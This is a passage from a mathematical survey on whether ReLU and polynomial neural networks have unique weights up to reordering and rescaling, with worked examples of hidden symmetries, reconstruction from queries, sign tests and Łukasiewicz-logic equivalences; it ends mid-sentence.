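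Both networks bend along the same three lines, but each neuron in the second is active on the opposite side of its line. They compute the same function because the incoming weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ add up to zero, so the linear terms from the three flips cancel. At the origin, for example, the first formula gives $0+0+0-6$ and the second gives $2+1+1-10$, which are both −6.

Such cancellations occur only when the weights satisfy an exact equation. Ramakrishnan proves that one-hidden-layer networks without hidden symmetries are dense in parameter space, so there is one arbitrarily close to any given network. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reports that Henning Petzka and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that generic weights of one-hidden-layer networks are unique up to reordering and rescaling.

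### How deeper bends fold

A neuron in the second layer receives an input that itself has bends. Take two first-layer neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and a second-layer neuron with the input

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 2.$$

This neuron switches where $z=0$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive, this is the segment of the line $x_1+2x_2=2$ from $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$. If only $x_1$ is negative, the first neuron is off and the equation becomes $x_2=1$, a horizontal ray going left from $(0,1)$. If only $x_2$ is negative, the equation becomes $x_1=2$, a vertical ray going down from $(2,0)$. If both are negative, $z$ is −2 and the neuron never switches.

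The neuron therefore switches along a path of three straight pieces, called a bent hyperplane, which folds where it crosses the first-layer bends $x_1=0$ and $x_2=0$. With more inputs, the pieces are parts of higher-dimensional hyperplanes, but the folds arise in the same way.

The folds in the bends show the order of the layers. When an input crosses the bend of an earlier neuron, that neuron switches on or off, which changes the slope of the later neuron's input and so the direction of its bend. The earlier neuron's bend stays straight at the crossing, because its input doesn't depend on the later neuron. So if only one of two crossing bends folds, it belongs to the later layer. If neither folds, the two neurons are in the same layer. Grillo and Montúfar prove that these rules hold for generic parameters, as long as all four pieces of bend that meet at the crossing are visible in the function.

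Sometimes one of the four pieces is missing. If the neuron above is the only one in the second layer and feeds directly into the output, the output is constant wherever $z$ is negative, and the first-layer bends disappear there. Only the part of the line $x_1=0$ above $(0,1)$ remains. Three pieces now meet at that point, and we can still tell from them which neuron comes first. The horizontal and slanted pieces belong to the later neuron because they border the region where the function is constant, while the vertical piece does not border it and so belongs to the earlier neuron.

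A first-layer bend is flat, so part of it is enough to determine the rest. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a single point can suffice in networks with two hidden layers, at least two inputs and at least two first-layer neurons. If at least one second-layer neuron is active somewhere on a first-layer neuron's hyperplane, then every generic network of the same architecture that computes the same function has a first-layer neuron with that hyperplane.

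Folds can also show how many layers a network needs. If neuron B's bend folds along neuron A's, and neuron C's bend folds along B's, then A, B and C must be in three different layers, in that order. The same order must hold in any generic network that computes the function, whatever its architecture. Grillo and Montúfar derive a depth hierarchy from this. For every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two, an open set of parameters gives functions that no shallower network with generic parameters can compute, however wide it is.

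The restriction to generic parameters matters here, because special weights can hide the order of the layers. Grillo and Montúfar give the example

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \min\{0,\ \max\{x_2-x_1+1,\ -x_2\}\},$$

which bends along three rays that start at $(1,0)$. They list three networks with two hidden layers that compute this function. In each of the three, a different ray comes from the first layer and the other two come from the second. In one of them, for instance, the first-layer neurons are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and the two second-layer neurons cancel exactly wherever $x_2$ is negative, which hides the rest of their bends.

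### Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction

Rolnick and Kording (2020), in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks*, turned this geometry into a procedure for recovering a network by observing only its outputs. They make two assumptions about the network. The first, which they call the linear regions assumption, is that the function's formula changes wherever a neuron switches, so no piece of any bend is hidden. The second is that the bend of every hidden neuron crosses the bends of all neurons in the layers directly before and after it. The procedure also needs to query the function at inputs of its own choosing. It works as follows:

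1. Draw random line segments through input space and search each one for points where the slope changes, by repeatedly halving the segment.
2. Around each such point, find more points on the same bend and fit a hyperplane to them.
3. Test whether the function also bends at distant points of this hyperplane. If it does, the bend is flat and belongs to a first-layer neuron. The equation of the hyperplane gives the neuron's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor.
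4. Starting from one of the remaining points, follow the bend until it meets the bend of a known neuron, cross over, and fit a new hyperplane on the other side. Continue until the path has crossed the bends of all neurons in the layer recovered last. If it cannot reach all of them, keep the point for a later layer.
5. Calculate the new neuron's weights from the folds. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each further layer, and finally solve linear equations for the output layer.

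The calculation in step 5 is easy to follow in the example with $z$. Suppose we know the first-layer neurons and have located the three pieces of the second-layer bend. To the left of $x_1=0$, the bend is the line $x_2=1$, so the neuron's input there must be $\alpha(x_2-1)$ for some unknown number $\alpha$. In the quadrant where both inputs are positive, it must be $\beta(x_1+2x_2-2)$. The two expressions have to agree on the line $x_1=0$, which gives $\alpha=2\beta$. Subtracting the first from the second then leaves

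$$\beta(x_1+2x_2-2) - 2\beta(x_2-1) = \beta x_1.$$

This difference is what the first neuron adds when it switches on, so the weight from that neuron is $\beta$. In the same way, the fold at $x_2=0$ gives a weight of $2\beta$ from the other neuron, and the bias is $-2\beta$. These are the original values 1, 2 and −2 multiplied by $\beta$. The size of $\beta$ is arbitrary because of rescaling, but its sign is not, because it determines the side of the bend where the neuron is active.

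The next layer usually determines these signs. In the example, the second-layer bend is horizontal to the left of $x_1=0$, so $x_1$ does not affect the second-layer neuron there. The first neuron must therefore be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, not $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$. In a larger network, the direction of a bend in each region depends on the summed contributions of all active neurons in the previous layer, and for generic weights only one choice of signs gives sums that match the bends.

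The last hidden layer has no layer of bends above it, so Grillo and Montúfar state Rolnick and Kording's theorem with an unknown sign for each neuron in that layer. Ramakrishnan's example shows that a network's function can leave these signs undetermined. The network in the example has only one hidden layer, which is therefore its last. It satisfies both of Rolnick and Kording's assumptions, the second trivially because there is no adjacent hidden layer.

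In their experiments, Rolnick and Kording recovered the weights of neurons and their arrangement in the network, up to reordering and rescaling. They describe reconstruction as frequently possible, and the procedure does have to stop where a bend cannot be followed to the necessary crossings. Changing one sign in the example is enough to remove a crossing. For

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 2,$$

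the second-layer bend stays at or to the right of $x_1=2$ and never meets the line $x_1=0$. Here we can still read both weights off the direction of the bend, because there are as many inputs as first-layer neurons. With more neurons than inputs, the direction of the bend in a single region gives fewer equations than there are unknown weights, and the missing folds matter more. The crossing condition is thus sufficient for recovery but not always necessary.

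Even a successful reconstruction shows only that the network is unique, up to the last layer's signs, among networks that satisfy the assumptions. A network that violates them could still compute the same function with different weights. Ruling that out takes a separate argument, which the theorems below provide to different degrees.

### Which architectures have identifiable parameters

In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) took each architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before it and constructed a network whose weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling. According to their abstract, the weights are unique among all networks that compute the same function, but the theorem establishes this only for comparisons with generic networks. As *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* restates the theorem,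 the generic network need only match the constructed one on some open set of inputs, and the constructed weights may depend on that set.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, covered architectures that have at least two inputs and hidden layers all at least as wide as the input. They built networks layer by layer so that each new layer's bends cross all those of the layer before, and applied Rolnick and Kording's reconstruction. By itself, this shows uniqueness only among networks that satisfy the reconstruction's assumptions.

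Later work found two problems with the proof. Ramakrishnan gives an example that meets the conditions of one of the proof's lemmas but contradicts the lemma's conclusion, because of the unresolved signs. Grillo and Montúfar point out that the construction also does not appear to keep every crossing visible. In a small example with two neurons per layer, every neuron in a later layer is off near one of the crossings, so that crossing cannot be seen in the function.

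A May 2026 theorem by Grillo and Montúfar shows that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has a nonempty open set of parameters that are identifiable among all parameters, including nongeneric ones. These architectures include all those that Grigsby and colleagues considered, so the existence of identifiable parameters for those architectures does not depend on the earlier proof.

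| Theorem | Architectures | Weights unique among |
|---|---|---|
| Phuong and Lampert | No layer wider than the one before, input and hidden widths at least two | Generic parameters |
| Grigsby and colleagues | Every hidden layer at least as wide as the input, input width at least two | Parameters that satisfy Rolnick and Kording's assumptions |
| Grillo and Montúfar | Input and hidden widths at least two | All parameters |

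For example, only the last of these theorems covers a network with ten inputs and hidden layers of five and eight neurons, because the second hidden layer is wider than the first and both are narrower than the input.

### How the 2026 proof works

Grillo and Montúfar first exclude coincidences by requiring the parameters to be generic, which means they meet two conditions. First, within every region, the bends of a layer must cross in general position (in the plane, for example, no three pass through one point) and must avoid the corners formed by earlier layers. Second, every product of successive weight matrices must have the largest possible rank, whichever neurons are active. Parameters that violate either condition satisfy one of finitely many polynomial equations in the weights, so they have measure zero. In a generic network, a piece of a bend can be invisible only where every neuron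 in some later layer is inactive.

They then construct a network in which all bends are visible on a chosen bounded part of input space. The bends of the first layer are nearly parallel there and do not meet. One first-layer neuron points in roughly the opposite direction from the others, so that at least one neuron is active at every input. In one dimension, for example, at least one of the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(3-x)$ is always active, since the third is active below 3 and the first above 1.

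The second layer's bends must cross all of the first layer's bends. If the first layer has $n$ neurons, take one point on each of its $n$ bends. The orientation of the neurons ensures that the layer maps these points to $n$ linearly independent points in its output space, so exactly one hyperplane passes through them. A second-layer neuron that switches between active and inactive at this hyperplane has a bend that crosses all $n$ first-layer bends. The second layer's neurons switch at slightly shifted and tilted copies of the hyperplane, again with one neuron pointing against the others. For each later hidden layer, Grillo and Montúfar repeat the step inside a region where the network built so far is linear. Small changes to the weights preserve both the crossings and their visibility, so the parameters with these properties include an open set.

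Suppose that another generic network of the same architecture computes the same function. The visible bends and the jumps in slope across them depend only on the function, and for generic networks the folds determine which bend belongs to the earlier layer. The other network must therefore have the same crossings and also satisfy Rolnick and Kording's assumptions. Their reconstruction then applies to both networks, so all hidden layers agree up to reordering and rescaling, except perhaps for the signs of neurons in the last hidden layer.

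To settle those signs, suppose that the two networks have opposite signs for a group $J$ of neurons in the last hidden layer. By the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) - t$, flipping these neurons would change the function's linear part in a region by

$$-W^{(L+1)}D_J W^{(L)}D_{S_{L-1}}W^{(L-1)}\cdots D_{S_1}W^{(1)},$$

where $D_J$ is a diagonal matrix that keeps the neurons in $J$ and sets the rest to zero, and each $D_{S_\ell}$ does the same for the neurons of layer $\ell$ that are active in the region. In a region that the bend of a neuron in $J$ passes through, every earlier layer has at least one active neuron. The rank condition then guarantees that the product is not zero. The flip would change the function, so the signs must agree.

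This proves uniqueness among generic parameters, but a network with nongeneric parameters might still compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar rule this out by comparing dimensions. The functions computed on their open set have as many degrees of freedom as the parameters do after accounting for rescaling, while nongeneric parameters produce only a lower-dimensional set of functions. An open set therefore remains after removing every parameter whose function can also be computed with nongeneric parameters.

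The argument needs at least two neurons per layer. If a hidden layer has only one neuron, all later neurons depend on the single number it outputs, so their bends cannot cross in the required way. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with such a layer have no identifiable parameters, though they call this part of the conjecture somewhat speculative.

### An open set need not be most of parameter space

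In the title of Grillo and Montúfar's paper, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, "most" refers to architectures, not to the parameters of any one architecture. The open set of identifiable parameters could be a tiny fraction of parameter space, and the networks in the proof have an unusual arrangement of nearly parallel bends. Grillo and Montúfar list the volume and distribution of the identifiable parameters among their open questions.

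Nonidentifiable parameters can also fill an open set. For example, a second-layer neuron never switches on if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, because its inputs from the first layer are never negative. Its outgoing weights can then take any values without affecting the function. A small change to the incoming weights and bias leaves them negative, so the same is true of all nearby networks. If each sign is independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, a second-layer neuron with ten inputs has this property with probability $2^{-11}$, or about 1 in 2,000. With two inputs, the probability is 1 in 8. Other open sets consist of minimal nonidentifiable networks, which have no such useless neuron.

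For networks with polynomial activations, if one generic parameter is identifiable, then all generic parameters are. Gegenfurtner and colleagues note that this does not hold for deep ReLU networks. In those networks, the neurons that are active and the inputs that activate them vary from one part of parameter space to another.

An existence theorem therefore does not establish whether a given trained network has unique weights. Establishing that requires conditions on the network itself, such as those in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, whose proof identifies the weights one layer at a time. If the network that generates the data meets these conditions, any network of the same architecture that predicts its outputs with zero expected error has the same weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

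## Symmetries of ReLU networks beyond reordering and rescaling

These two networks have two hidden neurons each and compute the same function:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 1.$$

The networks $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 1$ compute the same function. This follows from applying $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) + u$ with $u=x$ and $u=1-x$. The added terms $x$ and $1-x$ sum to 1, which becomes the output bias of the second network. For example, both networks equal 1 at $x=0.5$ and 3 at $x=3$ and $x=-2$. Reordering and positive rescaling cannot turn one network into the other, because each neuron in the second is active on the opposite side of its bend from the neuron in the first that bends at the same point.

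### Flips in networks with one hidden layer

The same calculation works for any network $f(x) = c + \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$. Replacing the neurons in a group $J$ with their mirror images leaves over the linear function $\sum_{i\in J} a_i(w_i\cdot x+b_i)$. The output bias can absorb this only if it is constant, so the flip preserves the function exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in J} a_i w_i = 0.$$

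The output bias then increases by $\sum_{i\in J}a_ib_i$. With several outputs, the equation must hold for each output. No flip is possible if the incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, as they typically are when there are at least as many inputs as neurons. With more neurons than inputs, the vectors are always dependent, but a flip still requires the outgoing weights of the flipped neurons to be the coefficients of a linear dependence among their incoming weight vectors.

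In *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (2020), Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu simplify a network by removing redundant neurons, much as Sussmann did for tanh, and rewriting each pair of mirror-image neurons as one neuron plus a linear function. They prove that if two simplified networks compute the same function, reordering, rescaling and flips alone can turn one into the other.

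As for tanh, the proof subtracts one network from the other, but it isolates each neuron by its bend instead of its poles. The same classification holds for leaky ReLU, except that its slope $\mu$ for negative inputs changes the leftover term from $u$ to $(1+\mu)u$.

Mirror-image pairs need separate treatment because they can be useful. The function $x$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and no single ReLU neuron can compute it. Its weights are far from unique, since

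$$x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-t) - t$$

for every number $t$. Petzka and colleagues also give a network with six neurons, no two of them active on the same half of the plane, that computes the zero function:

$$\begin{aligned}&\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-y)\\&\quad-\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y)=0.\end{aligned}$$

The three pairs compute $x$, $y$ and $-(x+y)$.

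In 2026, Ramakrishnan derived the classification algebraically, by putting each network into a standard form with merged neurons, outgoing weights of 1, −1 or 0, and a fixed order. The paper includes a short program that does this. Two networks with one output compute the same function exactly when their standard forms agree or differ by pairs $\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u_i)$ whose linear functions $u_i$ sum to a constant that the output biases cancel. Ramakrishnan also gives a test that rules out flips, which requires that no sum of the vectors $a_iw_i$ be zero, even after some of them change sign. This test is stricter than necessary. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ fails it because $1-1=0$, yet its weights are unique, since flipping either neuron or both would change the slope on the far left.

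### What depth adds

Neurons in the second layer receive only nonnegative numbers $y_1, y_2, \dots$ from the first. This allows hidden symmetries that survive small changes to the weights, unlike the hidden symmetries of networks with one hidden layer. The simplest comes from dead neurons, the neurons described earlier that never switch on.

A neuron can also be always on. If its weights and bias are all positive, its input is never negative and the ReLU does nothing. Its bias is then interchangeable with the biases of the next layer. For example,

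$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1+2y_2+1) - 1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1+2y_2+5) - 5$$

for all nonnegative $y_1$ and $y_2$. Two such neurons can also be mixed, as in a linear network. Both $\mathrm{ReLU}(2y_1+y_2+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1+2y_2+1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(3y_1+y_2+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2y_1+2y_2+1)$ equal $y_1-y_2$. A single neuron cannot replace the pair, because $y_1-y_2$ has no upper or lower limit, whereas a multiple of one ReLU plus a constant always has one or the other.

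Always-on neurons also make flips easier. They can absorb the linear function that a flip leaves behind, so the flipped neurons no longer have to satisfy an exact equation. Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out how many always-on neurons this takes. Two are enough to allow every combination of flips if the next layer is a single output and the previous layer has at least two neurons.

Petzka and colleagues doubted that neurons with only positive weights are common in practice. In a small network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, about half of each neuron's incoming weights were negative. But they noted that a neuron can also be always on for more complicated reasons.

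In *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, Grigsby and colleagues describe further mechanisms. Two neurons in adjacent layers may never be active at the same input, and then the weight between them may not matter. For instance,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 1\big)$$

is the same function for every $w\le 0$. When $x$ is positive, $w$ is multiplied by zero, and when $x$ is negative, the outer neuron is off.

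More generally, the outputs of a layer may satisfy a linear equation wherever a neuron in the next layer is active. Take $y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, followed by the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1+y_2-3)$. This neuron is active only for $x>2$, where $y_1-y_2=1$. We can therefore add any small multiple of $y_1-y_2-1$ to its input without changing its output. For example, adding $0.5(y_1-y_2-1)$ gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5y_1+0.5y_2-3.5)$.

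A first-layer bend can also disappear because every later neuron is off there. With $y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, consider

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1-y_2-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(2y_1-3y_2-4).$$

Neither second-layer neuron can switch on until $x_1$ exceeds 1, so the first neuron is already linear wherever it affects the output, and the function has no bend at $x_1=0$. Replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+t)$ and the biases −1 and −4 with $-1-t$ and $-4-2t$ leaves the function unchanged for any $t\ge -1$. At $(3,0)$, for example, both second-layer neurons output 2 when $t=0$. When $t=1$, they output $4-2$ and $8-6$, which both still equal 2.

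If there is only one second-layer neuron, a hidden bend also allows flips. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-1\big) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)-1\big).$$

At $(3,-1)$ both sides equal $2$, since $3-0-1 = 4-1-1 = 2$. Flipping the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ leaves a linear term, which the neuron with the hidden bend absorbs.

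### A test that needs only the signs of the weights

Gegenfurtner and colleagues proved in May 2026 that these mechanisms are the only ones for a class of networks with two hidden layers. The first hidden layer must have at least two neurons, but no more than the number of inputs. The paper calls these three-layer bottleneck networks, counting the output layer. If the first layer's weight matrix has full rank, the layer can produce any combination of nonnegative outputs. How a second-layer neuron behaves across these combinations depends largely on the signs of its weights and bias.

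A generic network of this kind is nonidentifiable exactly when at least one of the following holds:

- Some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is dead.
- Some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
- There is a first-layer neuron from which every second-layer neuron receives a positive weight, while all other second-layer weights and all second-layer biases are negative. That neuron's bend is then hidden.

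Gegenfurtner and colleagues also describe the whole fiber for generic parameters. If there are no dead neurons and no hidden bend, the first layer is unique up to reordering and rescaling, and the only other freedom is the flips and mixing that the always-on neurons allow. If there is a hidden bend and at least two second-layer neurons, the fiber is a single one-parameter family up to trivial symmetries, obtained by sliding the bend as above. With one second-layer neuron, there are up to $2^{n_1-1}$ such families, where $n_1$ is the number of first-layer neurons, because each of the other first-layer neurons can be flipped or not.

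This description gives a polynomial-time test of whether two generic networks in the class compute the same function:

1. Read off from the signs whether each network has a hidden bend, and remove any dead neurons.
2. If neither has a hidden bend, match the first-layer neurons up to order and positive factors. Then compare the second-layer bends, the jumps in slope across them and the linear formula in one region.
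3. If both have a hidden bend, match all the other first-layer neurons and solve for the distance $t$ by which the hidden bend has moved. With one second-layer neuron, the orientations of the matched neurons show which ones to flip, so there is no need to try all the combinations.

The method does not extend easily. If the first layer has more neurons than there are inputs, its outputs cover only a union of lower-dimensional pieces, and the number of activation patterns to check may grow exponentially. Gegenfurtner and colleagues suspect that their class of networks is close to the limit of what an efficient test can handle.

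### How often hidden symmetries occur

The sign test also shows how common identifiable networks are within this class. If each second-layer weight and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, a network with $n_1$ and $n_2$ neurons in its hidden layers is identifiable with probability

$$(1-2^{-n_1})^{n_2} - n_1 2^{-(n_1+1)n_2}.$$

The first term excludes dead and always-on neurons, and the second excludes hidden bends. The probability is 53% with two neurons in each layer and 99% with ten. It is much lower when a narrow layer is followed by a wide one. With 5 neurons and then 100, only about 4% of networks are identifiable, because at least one of the 100 second-layer neurons is likely to have five weights and a bias that all share the same sign.

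No such formula is known for deeper networks. Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension, the number of independent directions in which small parameter changes can alter the function. It is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, since each hidden neuron has one rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. A value below this bound suggests continuous hidden symmetries.

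For each architecture, they drew 5,000 random networks with a standard initialization and one output. They computed the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters at random input points, then the rank of the resulting matrix. They used 100 times as many points as the largest possible dimension, or 31,000 points for a network with ten inputs and three hidden layers of width 10. The table shows the results for networks with as many inputs as neurons per hidden layer, along with the probabilities from the formula above for two hidden layers.

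| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 | Share of networks that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 99% | over 99.9% | are identifiable, by the sign test |
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% | have full functional dimension |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% | have full functional dimension |

The rows measure slightly different things. Full functional dimension does not rule out isolated alternatives. For example, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has full functional dimension but also a hidden symmetry. The sampled rank can also be too low if the sample misses every input where some parameter affects the output, although Grigsby and colleagues report that their conclusions do not depend on the sample size. Even so, the difference between two and three hidden layers is large. The second layer's outputs no longer cover all lists of nonnegative numbers, so third-layer neurons have more ways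 to be always on, always off or otherwise restricted.

The rise with width seems to come from the extra inputs, because when Grigsby and colleagues kept five inputs and widened only the hidden layers, the share of networks with full dimension fell slightly. They suggest that two bends are more likely to cross in a higher-dimensional input space. They also suggest that greater depth makes activations more variable, so neurons are more often dead or hide earlier bends.

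The measured dimensions also clustered at values about one layer width apart, which Grigsby and colleagues could not fully explain. They ruled out dead neurons because a dead neuron with as many outgoing weights as incoming ones lowers the dimension by twice the width. But in these networks, a dead neuron in the last hidden layer has only one outgoing weight, so it lowers the dimension by the width plus one, which is close to the observed spacing.

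These figures describe networks at initialization. Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training to future work.

### Identifiable pairs of layers in a nonidentifiable network

One might hope to check a deep network two layers at a time. This works for polynomial activations under suitable conditions, but Gegenfurtner and colleagues showed that it fails for ReLU. The following network follows their recipe. The first layer computes $y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and the next two layers compute

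$$\begin{aligned}u_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-y_1-2y_2), & u_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2y_1-y_2),\\ v_1&=\mathrm{ReLU}(5-u_1-2u_2), & v_2&=\mathrm{ReLU}(5-2u_1-u_2).\end{aligned}$$

The first and second layers pass the sign test because every second-layer neuron has negative weights and a positive bias. The second and third layers also pass it when we treat them as a separate network whose inputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ can be any real numbers. In that network $u_1$ and $u_2$ can be arbitrarily large, so the third-layer neurons switch on and off.

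In the full network, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are never negative, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ stay between 0 and 1. The inputs to the third-layer neurons are then always at least 2, so both neurons are always on. Raising one of their biases from 5 to 6 and adjusting the output biases to compensate leaves the function unchanged, so the network is not identifiable. This redundancy arises only because the first layer limits the range of the second, which keeps the third layer on, so finding it requires tracking the range of possible values through all the layers.

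### Minimal networks with continuous redundancy

By Sussmann's theorem, the weights of a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer are unique up to trivial symmetries. The ReLU identity at the start of this section shows that this is not true of every minimal ReLU network. The networks in the identity are minimal because a function with two bends needs two neurons. But the identity holds only for special weights, so it does not rule out uniqueness for generic ReLU networks.

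Grillo and Montúfar refuted this too by constructing an open set of minimal ReLU networks whose weights can vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. Small random changes to the weights therefore do not remove the redundancy, nor does reducing each layer to the smallest possible width.

The network $f$ with the hidden bend is a small example of the same phenomenon. Its weights vary with $t$, and because the hidden bend depends only on signs, nearby networks have the same freedom. To see that $f$ is minimal, consider what would happen with fewer neurons:

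- With only one first-layer neuron, the function would depend on a single weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which $f$ does not.
- With only one second-layer neuron, the function would be constant wherever that neuron is off. The only region where $f$ is constant is the one where both of its second-layer neurons are off, so the new neuron's bend would have to be the edge of that region. Beyond this edge, $f$ still bends along parts of three different lines, $x_2=0$, $x_1=2$ and $2x_1-3x_2=4$, and two first-layer neurons can supply only two.

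A network with one hidden layer can't compute $f$ either, because it bends only along entire lines and some of the bends of $f$ are rays.

### Complete identification through Łukasiewicz logic

Most of these results compare networks with the same architecture. In *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) look for rules that can turn any ReLU network into any other that computes the same function, even if their architectures differ. The affine identities that Vlačić and Bölcskei used for tanh cannot do this, because they never change the number of layers. For example, they cannot turn $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))$, which has two hidden layers, into $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which computes the same function with one.

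The rules come from Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Its versions of "or", "and" and "not" are

$$x\oplus y=\min(1,x+y),\qquad x\odot y=\max(0,x+y-1),\qquad \neg x=1-x.$$

Each of these can be built from ReLU neurons: the first is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)$, and the second is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$. Every formula therefore corresponds to a network with integer weights and biases. Conversely, Zhang and Bölcskei use an algorithm that extracts a formula from any such network if its inputs and output lie between 0 and 1 and it satisfies a mild nondegeneracy condition. They keep the formula as a layered graph, so that the original network can be recovered from it exactly.

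The result relies mainly on a classical theorem by the logician C. C. Chang, which states that if two formulas have the same truth value for all inputs, then finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one into the other. Two networks therefore compute the same function on the unit cube exactly when the axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's.

Some axioms correspond to familiar symmetries. The rule $x\oplus y=y\oplus x$, for instance, reorders neurons. Others change several layers at once. Written with ReLU, the rule $x\oplus(y\oplus z)=(x\oplus y)\oplus z$ becomes

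$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(1-y-z)-x\big)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y)-z\big).$$

At $x=0.2$, $y=0.3$ and $z=0.1$, both sides are 0.4. The identity can fail outside the unit cube: at $x=-1$ and $y=z=1$, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.

The method thus requires a bounded set of inputs, though the set need not be the unit cube. For real weights, Zhang and Bölcskei add axioms for multiplication by real numbers, which introduce the rescaling symmetry. A change of variables then extends the result to any bounded box of inputs and removes the condition that the output lie between 0 and 1.

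"Complete identification" here means that the axioms account for every case in which two nondegenerate networks compute the same function on the box, including all the hidden symmetries described above. The weights need not be unique. The intermediate steps of a derivation may be graphs that do not correspond to any network, and the theorem does not limit the number of steps. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' result covers far fewer networks but gives the equivalent weights explicitly.

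## Polynomial networks and attention layers

Networks with the activation $\sigma(t)=t^r$, for a whole number $r\ge 2$, compute polynomials whose coefficients are polynomials in the weights. Finding all the weights that give a function therefore means solving a system of polynomial equations. Because these equations are polynomial, the number of independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function is the same at almost every point of parameter space, unlike in ReLU networks.

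### One hidden layer as a tensor

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons that square what they receive, and one output. Since

$$x^2+y^2=\Big(\frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2,$$

a network whose neurons each read one input computes the same function as one whose neurons both read the two inputs. At $(3,1)$, for example, the left side is $9+1$ and the right side is $8+2$. Any other rotation of the two weight vectors works equally well, so the hidden symmetries form a continuous family.

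Every network of this architecture has such a family. The network has six weights, and rescaling the two neurons accounts for two directions in weight space, which leaves four. The polynomial $px^2+qxy+sy^2$ has only three coefficients, so at least one more direction leaves the function unchanged. Larger quadratic networks with a single output and at least two hidden neurons also allow weight changes beyond rescaling that leave the function unchanged.

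A second output can remove this freedom, as in the 3-2-2 network from the beginning, which has three inputs, two squaring neurons and two outputs. Suppose the outputs are

$$f_1=(x_1+x_3)^2+x_2^2,\qquad f_2=(x_1+x_3)^2+2x_2^2.$$

Rotating the two weight vectors preserves $f_1$ but changes $f_2$. To find the neurons from the outputs, we can look for linear combinations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are multiples of a perfect square. Every combination has the form $\alpha(x_1+x_3)^2+\beta x_2^2$, which is a multiple of a perfect square only if $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero. Up to scale, the only nonzero combinations that qualify are $2f_1-f_2=(x_1+x_3)^2$ and $f_2-f_1=x_2^2$, so the outputs determine both neurons up to order and scale.

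The general version of this argument uses tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of indices. If $w_{ni}$ is the weight from input $i$ to neuron $n$ and $v_{kn}$ is the weight from neuron $n$ to output $k$, a quadratic network computes

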